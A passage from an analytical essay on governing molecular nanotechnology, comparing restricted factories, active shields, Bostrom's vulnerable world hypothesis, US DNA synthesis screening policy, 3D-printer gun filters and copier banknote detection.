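Built-in limits reduce the need to trust owners, but someone still has to decide what the limits are. Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that approving products would depend partly on human institutions, and their Center wanted a global administration to run the system. Its staff would have a power no owner had, because a design they approved could go into production in every factory at once.

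Suppose that inventors submit a million designs a year, 100 of them seriously dangerous, and that reviewers catch 99% of those. On average, one dangerous design a year would still enter the library, and any of the 100 million factories could then build it. This would be less serious than a breach because the library could withdraw the design as soon as someone noticed, though not the products people had already made. Reviewers who consider one product at a time might also miss products that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as a crop sprayer and a machine that makes very fine powder.

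The people who hold the signing key must be even more trustworthy. A thief with that key could sign the design for an unrestricted factory, and every restricted factory in the world would accept it as genuine. This happened on a small scale in 2010, when hackers worked out the key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software. They could do so because Sony had repeatedly used the same number where it needed a new random one for each signature.

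One remedy is to divide the key among several people. Suppose five people hold shares, any three can sign a design, and each has a 1% chance of turning corrupt in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least three turn corrupt that year is about one in 100,000. Finding and watching five reliable people is also much easier than finding and watching 10,000 reliable assembler operators, let alone 100 million owners, and this is probably the best argument for built-in limits. But the five would not be independent if they all lived under one government that could order them to sign. That government could also order them to refuse, and so decide what everyone else could make.

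The engineers who build the first restricted factory would also have to be trusted, because they would need to know how to build an unrestricted one and might already have done so during development. Phoenix and Treder called for careful security at that stage but did not say who should provide it.

Built-in restrictions also limit only the factories that have them. Freitas observes that a safe version of a technology does not stop anyone building a dangerous one. In their book, available on the Foresight Institute's site, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit thought it wise to assume that someone would eventually escape the rules and make new weapons. They wrote that the chief purpose of rules like theirs must be "to buy time" for people to develop defences, a task they considered by far the greatest challenge they had discussed.

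## The case for wide access and strong defences

If rules about assemblers can only give us time to build defences, the defences matter more than the rules. Some people go further and expect any restriction to fail eventually, or to end up serving whoever enforces it. They would allow wide access to the technology and focus on making society hard to harm. Wide access might help, because more people would be looking for dangers and working on remedies.

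Hardly anyone argues that everyone should be allowed to own an unrestricted assembler. The people discussed below all accept some limits, and differ mainly over how much protection they expect defences to provide.

### Reynolds's three options

In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), the law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds compared three policies for molecular nanotechnology: banning it, restricting it to the military, and regulating it modestly while civilians do most of the research.

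He thought a ban would be hard even to define. A ban on only building assemblers would leave nearly all the research leading up to one legal, and the last step would continue in secret. A ban that included this research would also cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would have little to look for, since the main tools at the time were computers and scanning microscopes, and laboratories often built their own microscopes. Like Freitas, he expected a ban to leave the technology to whoever ignored it.

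Reynolds was wary of military secrecy, though he could see why it might appeal to a government. Steamships and repeating rifles had let Western powers dominate the nineteenth century, and nanotechnology might do the same for somebody in the twenty-first. His doubts came from America's experience with atomic secrets. Some atomic information is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. One small company with no government contracts applied for a patent and learned that its staff could not lawfully see their own invention until investigators had cleared them. Reynolds expected more such trouble with nanotechnology, because experiments are cheaper and more people have the knowledge. He also thought secret programmes would produce less reliable machines, since fewer outsiders would find the faults. A military that controlled a cure for ageing could also offer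 it to its political supporters.

That left modest regulation, modelled on the rules for recombinant DNA. Reynolds especially liked the role of professional culture, because colleagues notice misconduct that officials would miss. He was willing to add export controls, built-in safeguards and perhaps licences for the riskiest devices, such as general-purpose self-replicating machines, though he expected determined criminals to get round a licence through theft, bribery or blackmail. He also worried that very strict rules could defeat their own purpose. In one of his examples, American law required such tight limits on toxic chemicals in the workplace that by 1990 the regulator had controlled only ten of them.

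The record of biotechnology is good evidence that modest rules can prevent accidents. It is weaker evidence that they can prevent deliberate misuse, because biologists wrote their guidelines with careless colleagues in mind. Reynolds himself considered malice the real problem with nanotechnology, but he took comfort from the fact that many governments had held biological weapons for decades without making significant military use of them. However, a lone attacker may not fear retaliation as a government does. The anthrax letters of 2001 are the obvious counterexample, although they killed only five people.

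### Active shields

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's answer to attackers who get past the rules was the active shield, the automated defence that Joy later rejected. Such a shield has to cope with anything an intelligent enemy might build, so testing it against nature or clumsy users would not be enough. Drexler proposed to develop it through a contest:

1. Inside sealed assembler laboratories, which let out only information, some competitors design dangerous replicators and others design machines to stop them. Engineers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems could all join in.
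2. The two kinds of machine fight, and both sides use the results to improve their designs. The organisers are in effect running both halves of an arms race on a tiny scale.
3. The most promising shields go on to larger trials in Earth-like environments in space.

He expected the defenders to have the advantage. Both sides would use similar technology, but the defenders would be there first, with stockpiles, local knowledge and allies. An attacker would have to gather materials in secret on territory that the shield already patrolled. Similarly, an immune system that recognises a germ can call on the resources of the whole body. Living things have fought replicators for billions of years, and though they often fail, they have succeeded often enough to survive.

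Much of the technology for defence might come from peaceful products. In their book on the Foresight Institute's site, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit hoped that people could adapt machines first made to protect ecosystems or fight infections. They thought development might take several decades, or perhaps a few years with help from "smart machines".

A shield would not have to destroy every replicator, only to destroy them faster than they multiply. Suppose that unopposed replicators double in number every T hours, and that the shield destroys each one at an average rate of d per hour. After t hours, their number will have changed by a factor of

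e^((ln 2 / T − d)t)

This shrinks if d is greater than ln 2 / T, meaning that the average replicator survives for less than about 1.44 T. With a doubling time of one hour, the shield has to find and destroy replicators within 87 minutes on average. For the replicator that Drexler sketched in 1986, which copies itself in 1,000 seconds, the limit is 24 minutes. The shield would have to be this quick wherever a replicator could find food and energy, including in soil and under the sea.

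Drexler's optimism also depended on who was attacking. He thought the outcome of an open-ended arms race between powers with assemblers would be hard to predict, so he relied on the "leading force", his term for the first organisation to develop assemblers, to use its lead to stop rivals from catching up. The shield would then face only what criminals could build in secret. This makes the defence more believable, but the plan begins with one organisation far ahead of everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with wide access.

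### Many independent defenders

The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a later book chapter, proposes keeping the shield without the monopoly. It describes two traps. One is "small kills all", in which fewer and fewer people are needed to cause greater destruction. The other is a world government strong enough to prevent that, which nobody could correct if it failed or fell into the wrong hands.

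The proposed middle course is a multipolar active shield, in which several independent powers each run a part. The powers would monitor one another and everyone else, and if one attacked unlawfully, the others would have enough combined force to stop it.

Suppose there are seven defenders, and each has a 5% chance of turning on the others in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that a majority turns in the same year is about 1 in 5,000, whereas a single defender with the same failings would have a 5% chance of going bad. But the chance that at least one of the seven turns is about 30% a year. Having seven defenders instead of one would replace a fairly rare catastrophe with frequent smaller fights, so it helps only if the fights stay small.

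The defenders would also have a lot to watch. A nuclear weapons programme is large, and ordinary people have no private reason to handle uranium, but someone with molecular machines could make a dangerous quantity of weapons in a small building, perhaps a home. The Foresight Institute suggests a less intrusive way to monitor this, using a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. A bomb-sniffing dog reveals whether a bag contains explosives and nothing else about it. Similarly, sensors could encrypt their recordings, and software could release them only if they matched criteria everyone had agreed beforehand.

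ThinThread, a prototype at the US National Security Agency, is a precedent for part of this idea. It would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause, but the agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections. Leaks are a further problem, because defenders can see another defender's illegal attack but may not see one secretly passing on data.

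Nobody has worked out how to deploy such a shield safely. Whoever installed one first might be able to dominate everyone else, and rivals who feared this might attack before it was ready. The chapter recommends open designs and simultaneous deployment, but admits that it has "no simple answer" and that the shield might itself turn out to be a permanent military takeover. A balanced system would work only if the United States and China gave up much of their military power, and it is hard to see why they would. The chapter is best read as a list of requirements for a shared defence, since nobody could yet build one from it.

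### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, starts with more modest defences. He wants people to speed up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to prefer those that work without a central authority. He first argued for this in his late November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025) restated the argument a year later in *d/acc*, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

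Buterin's reasoning is partly political. He thinks free societies depend on defence being easy. Where attacking is easy, catastrophe is a constant risk, and someone can always take power by offering protection and then refuse to leave. Spreading technology widely without improving defence reduces neither danger. Central control makes the controller a new danger, and a general slowdown rewards whoever cheats.

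He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, people carry pocket devices that detect the virus, and anyone can look up how to make the vaccine. About 60% of people follow the basic advice to wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough for the outbreak to fade within two months.

The arithmetic is believable because partial measures multiply. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect four others. If filters prevent half of those infections, and masks and isolation prevent 60% of the rest, each person infects on average

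4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

others, and the disease dies out. Nobody had to find out who released the virus or persuade everyone to cooperate. Air filters also prevent ordinary colds, so they are worth having even if no attack ever comes, and unlike an active shield they do not frighten the neighbours.

This is the most attractive kind of defence in the debate, but it is hard to apply to assemblers. Buterin's essay is mostly about AI, disease and computer security, and he describes no way to stop a factory from making missiles that is as cheap and harmless as an air filter.

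The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety, who said his defences might take half a century to build while dangerous AI might be only a few years away. He proposed two stopgaps in reply. The first is legal liability for harm, which would extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and so give everyone a reason to secure their machines. If that was not enough, industrial AI chips could be made to stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. He calls both measures temporary, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do today. Even so, accepting a central switch while the defences are unfinished is a large concession from somebody so wary of central control.

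### The years before the shield is ready

Drexler saw the same difficulty in 1986, when he wrote that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop all of them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Defenders have to prepare for every design an attacker might use. People might therefore be able to build the replicators years before anyone can build that system.

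The risk adds up over those years. If the chance of a disastrous attack is 5% a year, a ten-year gap carries a 40% risk and a three-year gap 14%. Shortening the gap helps, and so does keeping the yearly risk low. Wide access probably raises the yearly risk, because more people could attempt an attack. It might also shorten the gap by putting more people to work on defences, but if it doubled the yearly risk to 10%, the gap would have to shrink from ten years to less than five to keep the total risk the same.

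The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* gives another reason to doubt that defences will be ready. People usually make a technology safe by releasing early versions, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. They can't do this if the first failure may be a catastrophe. Drexler's contests would restore some trial and error, since a failure inside a sealed laboratory would do little harm. But a microscopic laboratory is a poor model of an ocean, and a real attacker might choose a design that no contestant had tried.

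### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Defenders might also never catch up. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

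Szilard could not have explained to his colleagues why they should keep quiet without revealing the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery. Once cities began to explode, governments could have banned glass and seized batteries, but they could never have collected every piece. A few hundred people who each decided to destroy a city could have destroyed civilisation without conspiring. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky. An unrestricted assembler that ran on ordinary carbon would raise much the same problem once its design was public and people could build one.

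In Bostrom's account, the world is vulnerable to such inventions because of three conditions, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition":

1. Governments cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime.
2. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

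The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from these conditions. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He argues that nobody has good grounds for being confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

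Besides the danger from small groups, he considers the possibility that a technology could reward whichever government strikes first. He lists atomically precise manufacturing among the possible examples, and Gubrud had earlier feared much the same thing.

The case against giving everyone an unrestricted assembler is mostly a matter of numbers. Suppose that all 8 billion people had one, and each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of using it for mass destruction in a given year. The chance that somebody would do so is

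1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^8,000,000,000 ≈ 99.97%

and the expected number of attackers is eight. To bring the risk down to 1% a year, each person's chance would have to be about one in 800 billion. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people.

### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four ways out:

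- Restrict technological development. Stopping all of it would be a catastrophe in itself, but people can slow down the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones. Bostrom had proposed this in 2002, and Buterin's position is close to it. They disagree about whether it is enough. Bostrom thinks it buys time, but cannot solve the problem if attackers keep the advantage even once the technology is mature.
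- Change people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from individuals and small groups by only 5–10%.
- Prevent crimes through extremely effective policing. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a camera and software watches the pictures, a system that would also suit a dictator.
- Establish global governance strong enough to make every country cooperate on the gravest dangers.

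The estimate for changing motives is low because no one knows whether a disaster would take one willing person, a thousand, or a million. Halving the number of willing people makes a difference only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if each of the six powers of ten in this range is equally likely, the risk falls by 0.3/6, or 5%. If the range covered only three powers of ten, the risk would fall by 10%.

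Bostrom argues that only policing and global governance together would protect against most black balls. He also thinks that waiting for a clear warning could be a mistake, because governments might have only days to respond but would need years to build such a system. He deliberately leaves open whether the protection would be worth the danger of abuse. In the meantime, he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

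### How much harm can one user do?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. His doubt is reasonable about the past, since no individual or small group has yet come close to destroying civilisation. It is less reassuring about a machine designed to make almost anything, because that could include weapons.

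Another reply is that the danger depends on how much harm a single successful attack does, as well as on the number of attackers. Bostrom's own examples show this with two technologies that are equally easy to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

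The table shows how many people each attacker would have to kill, on average, to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population, or 1.2 billion deaths.

| Share of people who attack | Attackers among 8 billion | Deaths per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 150 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 150,000 |

If eight attackers each killed a hundred people before defenders stopped them, 800 people would die. That would be terrible, but more people die on the world's roads every day. So near-certain misuse does not by itself make a technology too dangerous for wide access. With self-replicating weapons, much depends on how soon the defenders act. If the weapons double every hour, a shield that responds after ten hours faces about a thousandth as many as one that responds after twenty.

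Advocates of wide access can also propose giving people restricted nanofactories. Anyone who wanted to do great harm with one would first have to defeat its restrictions. Suppose again that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people want to do such harm, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of defeating the restrictions in a given year. The chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.8% a year, whereas with unrestricted machines all 8,000 could start at once. The 0.8% figure holds only if nobody who defeats the restrictions publishes the method.

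## Whether machines can be made to refuse orders: DNA synthesizers and 3D printers

A restricted nanofactory would have to refuse some of its owner's orders. None exists to test, but engineers and lawmakers have tried to make three existing machines refuse certain jobs: DNA synthesizers, 3D printers and colour copiers. The DNA synthesizer is the closest comparison because it builds molecules to order, and a few of those molecules could help someone kill a great many people. The 3D printer is the hardest to restrict because hobbyists can build their own and use it to print parts for another.

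### What a benchtop DNA synthesizer does

A benchtop DNA synthesizer is about the size of a small refrigerator. The user gives it a file with the desired sequence, written in the four letters (bases) of DNA. A computer passes the sequence to a device that dispenses tiny amounts of liquid. The machine adds one base to the end of each growing strand, washes away the leftovers and repeats. Each new base carries a chemical cap that stops another base from joining until the machine removes the cap.

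Some strands miss a base at every step, and this limits how long they can get. If a share q of the strands accepts each base, the share that is still correct after n steps is

q^n

If a DNA synthesizer adds each base correctly 99% of the time, about 30% of 120-base strands would be correct, 13% of 200-base strands and only 0.004% of 1,000-base strands. Many genes are longer than 1,000 bases.

An early study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, found that benchtop DNA synthesizers could reliably print up to 200 bases, and thought it very likely that newer ones would make longer, double-stranded DNA (NTI 2023). *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the think tank Institute for Progress, put the limit at 120 bases for the most capable machine it considered reliable. In 2026 most models still made single strands of about 200 bases or fewer, though a few systems could join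 short pieces into DNA as long as a gene.

Laboratories buy DNA synthesizers mainly for speed. A researcher can have short strands within hours instead of waiting for a delivery, which is especially useful far from the big suppliers in Europe and the United States. Labmate Online's *New partnerships expand access to on-demand DNA synthesis* (2026) reports that DNA Script, which makes the SYNTAX synthesizer, has signed up distributors in Latin America, Japan and South Korea.

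They are poor value for most other purposes. IFP lists the SYNTAX at $292,000 and gives a mail-order company's quote of $7,500 for a sequence of 12,000 bases. The price of one machine would therefore buy about 39 of these sequences, each a hundred times as long as the machine could print.

In forecasts that IFP produced with the forecasting platform Metaculus, the middle estimate for the first benchtop machine able to make 5,000 bases was September 2028, and for 10,000 bases July 2030. The forecasters expected makers to have sold about 54 of the 5,000-base machines worldwide by 2030, with a range of 11 to 172. If they are roughly right, there would be few enough machines for a regulator to keep a record of where each one is.

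### Why checks on mail-order suppliers miss it

Synthesis screening means checking a DNA order, and the customer who placed it, before making the DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the following years, private groups developed screening software, which gene synthesis companies used voluntarily. The paper describes the American system as the result of a series of reactive steps.

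The software compares an order with sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The length of a match matters because short strings often recur by chance. There are only about a million possible strings of ten bases, so a given one would appear by chance about 3,000 times in a genome the size of a human's. There are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible strings of fifty, so an exact match at that length is almost never a coincidence. Most false alarms occur because harmless organisms share genes with their dangerous relatives, and somebody has to judge whether the shared part matters.

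A mail-order DNA company can do all this because it sees the sequence before it ships anything. It also knows the customer's name and address and has a reason to ask questions. The maker of a benchtop synthesizer is involved only in the sale. The owner chooses the sequences later, perhaps for ten years, and nobody outside the laboratory need see them. So the machine has to either check the sequences itself or require outside approval before making them.

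### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

In 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance that recommended, but did not require, safeguards for benchtop DNA synthesizers. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office, manufacturers should identify sequences of concern before the machine prints them and verify that their customers are legitimate.

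On 29 April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone who took the funds would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. Machine makers were to check buyers and their institutions, track machines that changed hands, and sell any specialised chemicals only to legitimate users, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

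In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), came out on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. It was 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
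|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the screening | Mostly the suppliers themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the screeners |
| What suppliers screen | Each stretch of 200 bases, with a change due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 bases or more |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on selling them | The machine must also refuse unauthorised jobs |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Screeners and suppliers |
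| How long suppliers keep records | Three years, or eight if that was no great burden | At least eight years |

The first row may matter most, because a supplier that grades its own screening can pass with a poor system and may honestly believe it is good. Under the new policy, NIST itself will also attack the screening systems to find their weaknesses.

### A print job under the new policy

Suppose that a university biologist with a federal grant wants a benchtop synthesizer. Once the policy is in force, the process should go roughly as follows:

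1. She looks for a seller on a public list of "Adherent Suppliers". According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will maintain this list together with the Department of Agriculture.
2. The supplier verifies who she is. This is a much lighter check than the one on people who work with the most dangerous pathogens.
3. She enters a sequence. If it has 50 bases or more, it goes to a screener, a service that NIST has tested and verified.
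4. The screener compares it with NIST's list of sequences of concern. If the screener authorises the job, the machine prints it, and if not, the machine must refuse.
5. The screener reports a flagged order directly to a federal authority such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve.
6. The records stay on file for at least eight years.

A DNA synthesizer that screens orders resembles the restricted nanofactory, except that the nanofactory would build only approved designs. The DNA screener checks orders against a list of dangers and lets through anything that does not resemble one. That leaves biologists free to invent, but it makes safety depend heavily on the quality of the list.

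Some laboratories keep their machines off the internet, usually to protect trade secrets from hackers. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST must verify. In one possible method described by IFP, a central server screens the sequence and issues a digital certificate for that job alone, tied to a small hardware token. Someone carries the token into the laboratory, and the machine accepts the certificate and prints the sequence. SecureDNA, a screening provider, has already put such a system on benchtop machines.

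IFP argues against leaving the whole check to an offline machine. Such a machine can refuse an order, but it cannot report that the same person has tried five times, and its list of dangerous sequences goes out of date. Customers, however, reasonably worry that a machine connected to a server could leak the sequence of an unreleased drug. Requiring a certificate for each job addresses most of these problems but adds some delay.

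The penalties fall on the researcher and her university. NTI notes that a violation can bring an immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal money, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. False statements could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. These penalties give a university a strong reason to watch its own staff, which a chip in the machine could not do.

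### What the policy leaves out

The policy works through federal grants, so it does not bind private companies or hobbyists who take none. A supplier that serves both grant recipients and private buyers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI points out that the policy's own preamble presents it as a problem that responsible firms have to compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

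王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports what three American scientists told *Science* about the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed it, but found some of the wording vague and expected much extra work for university biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the rule for benchtop machines covers only new ones. The rule encourages, but does not require, makers to buy back old machines or take them in exchange.

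The old machines matter more the longer they stay in use. If owners replace a tenth of the original stock each year, half of it is still in use after five years. This gap matters less because the old machines make mostly short strands, and the policy should be in full force about a year before the forecasters expected the first 5,000-base model. Makers can also limit the use of old machines by controlling supplies. Under the Johns Hopkins Center's list of earlier duties, they should sell specialised chemicals only to legitimate users, even if nobody checked those users when they got the machine. An old DNA Script machine cannot run for long without DNA Script's supplies. The approach works badly for older designs that run on standard chemicals.

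Funding may be the larger problem. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list and test the screeners within about a year, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy was not certain the money would arrive. Without it, universities would have to buy from verified suppliers when none had been verified, which would probably lead to a delay or a return to relying on suppliers' promises. A later president could also rewrite the policy, since it is not a law.

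### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Only Congress can extend the duty to private buyers. Each chamber has a bipartisan bill, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them into one law covering every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, so NTI is aiming for early in the next one.

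*Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate proposal from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require screening by everyone who sells synthetic DNA to American customers, with audits and simulated attacks to check that the screening works.

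The companies that would have to obey such a law largely want it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter calling for one, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Manufacturers support it because those that already pay for screening would like their cheaper rivals to pay as well. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support among the reasons the idea has gained ground, but also names regulatory capture as a risk, since large firms could push for rules that small ones cannot afford.

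Britain published guidance in October 2024 that makes much the same recommendations to makers of benchtop synthesizers as the American guidance of 2023. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would create legal duties for companies selling synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This seems plausible for benchtop machines, since a small manufacturer would probably rather build one model than two. But the manufacturer could sell the same model abroad with the check switched off, and a rule about American grants would not prevent that.

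### How good are the screeners?

A machine that always follows its screening software is only as safe as that software is accurate. The software can miss a dangerous sequence or block a harmless one, and it is easy to reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Testers therefore need a shared set of sequences whose correct classification is known. Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* describes a comparison of several tools on a set that NIST assembled for this purpose. Such a baseline test can expose a bad tool, but it reveals little about how a tool will handle sequences unlike those in the set.

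A team led by Microsoft scientists ran a harder test and reported it in *Science* in October 2025. They took 72 proteins of concern, used AI to design tens of thousands of variants, and gave the corresponding DNA sequences to four screening tools. The tools initially missed some of the variants. After updates, they flagged on average about 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to work. The team based this judgment on computer predictions and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants were dangerous.

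The 97% and the tools' fast improvement are both encouraging. But that pace also shows that a list fixed in the factory would have been out of date within a few years. Any screener needs a way to receive updates, which is the best technical argument for requiring some kind of connection.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers, including benchtop makers, would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers would recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screen, that nine in ten of those recognise a given dangerous order, and that a malicious customer chooses a supplier at random. The chance of a refusal is

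0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

and the order goes through 28% of the time. That would be a poor lock. It is a better alarm, since under the American policy a refusal also produces a report to the authorities, and most people who tried would be reported on their first attempt. A refusal that nobody hears about is worth much less.

Sentinel Bio also wants to make it hard for criminals to tell which suppliers are careless. This is hard to combine with a public list of approved suppliers, which honest buyers need. A law that covered every supplier would remove the conflict.

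### RepRap, the printer that prints printers

A typical desktop 3D printer melts a plastic thread and lays it down in thin layers. Before printing, a program called a slicer turns the object's shape into thousands of small instructions, such as "move the nozzle two millimetres left while feeding plastic". The printer follows them one at a time, much like the constructors in Merkle's broadcast architecture.

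The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap ("replicating rapid prototyper") project at the University of Bath in 2005 to make a printer that could produce as much of itself as possible. The first model, Darwin, could print roughly half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The owner bought the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembled the machine by hand. In 2008 a Darwin printed the plastic parts for a second machine, which soon began printing parts for a third.

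RepRap is far from an autonomous replicator, since it needs a person and a parts shop. It still spread quickly, because Bowyer gave the designs away and let anyone change them. His team estimated that people built about 4,500 machines in the first two and a half years. If all the machines descended from one, their number doubled about every two and a half months. Some owners cut the parts from wood or bought them instead of printing them, so the true rate of copying was lower.

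Many of today's commercial 3D printers descend from RepRap designs, and a large share still run software that anyone can read and edit. This was an unplanned test of access control, and it shows that a rule about selling machines doesn't cover the ones people make at home.

### Laws to make printers refuse guns

In 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published the design of the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. Within days the US government told the group to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. Some states then passed laws regulating people and files. New Jersey, for instance, made it a crime in 2018 to give files for printing guns to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer.

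More recent proposals would regulate the machine or its buyer. A New York bill first introduced in 2023 would have required a criminal background check for anyone buying a printer that can make a gun. In early 2026, lawmakers in Washington State and California, and the governor of New York, proposed requiring new printers to have software that recognises gun designs and blocks them from being printed. Under California's Assembly Bill 2047, the state's justice department would approve the detection software and list the printers that are legal to sell.

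Supporters of filters have a fair point about ordinary users, since most people who buy a printer today never touch its software, and a filter would stop a curious teenager. Some printers could probably enforce one. In January 2025 the manufacturer Bambu Lab announced an update that made its printers check whether certain commands came from authorised software. After customers protested, the company added a mode that leaves out the check.

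Engineers who work on open hardware raise harder objections. The first is that a gun part has no fixed shape. A DNA sequence usually stops working if it is changed too much, but a designer can change the outside of a pistol grip almost at will. Many gun parts are also just tubes, springs and brackets. A filter has to infer a part's purpose from its shape, and it may receive only one part of the gun. If it runs inside the printer, it receives only nozzle movements, and the cheapest printers have too little computing power to reconstruct the shape from them.

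A filter that made 3D printers refuse to print gun parts would produce far more false alarms than correct refusals. Suppose that ten million printers each do 100 jobs a year, and that one job in 10,000 is a gun part. A filter that catches 95% of gun parts and wrongly stops 1% of everything else would block about 95,000 gun parts and ten million harmless objects a year. Fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be correct. A DNA supplier can telephone a customer about a flagged order, but ten million blocked print jobs would be too many to check that way.

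The law also doesn't clearly define what the filter should block. Federal law generally lets an adult who may own a gun make one for personal use, but some states forbid it or require a serial number. Whether printing a given file is legal may therefore depend on the printer's owner. Unless the printer could check who is using it and where, it would have to refuse lawful users along with unlawful ones.

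The last objection is that people can build their own printers and choose the software, which leaves no manufacturer to fine. A state could make it a crime to run a printer without a filter, but it would then have to enforce that law in home workshops. These laws could reduce casual gun printing, but they would do little to stop determined people with a parts list, who are the main concern in governing assemblers.

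### How copiers recognise banknotes

Colour copiers have an easier version of the problem and handle it better. Many have refused to copy banknotes for decades. In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified one of the patterns they detect, five small rings that appear on euro notes and many others, and named it the EURion constellation. Image-editing software uses a different detector, which a group of central banks developed and supplies to manufacturers. Adobe added it to Photoshop in 2003, at first without telling its customers.

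Photocopiers can be made to refuse banknotes because central banks decide what a banknote looks like. They can add a mark that a simple machine will recognise, and a copy without the mark is a worse copy. There are only so many kinds of banknote, and hardly anyone has a good reason to photocopy one at full size. A copier therefore needs no internet connection, special paper or information about its user. A few large firms make most copiers, and they adopted the detectors voluntarily.

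Even so, the detectors fall far short of stopping all counterfeiting. Digital printing accounted for less than 1% of the counterfeit money that American authorities recovered in 1995, but by 2013 inkjet and laser printers accounted for about 60%. The spread of cheap printers evidently outweighed any effect the detectors had, though there might have been more forgery without them.

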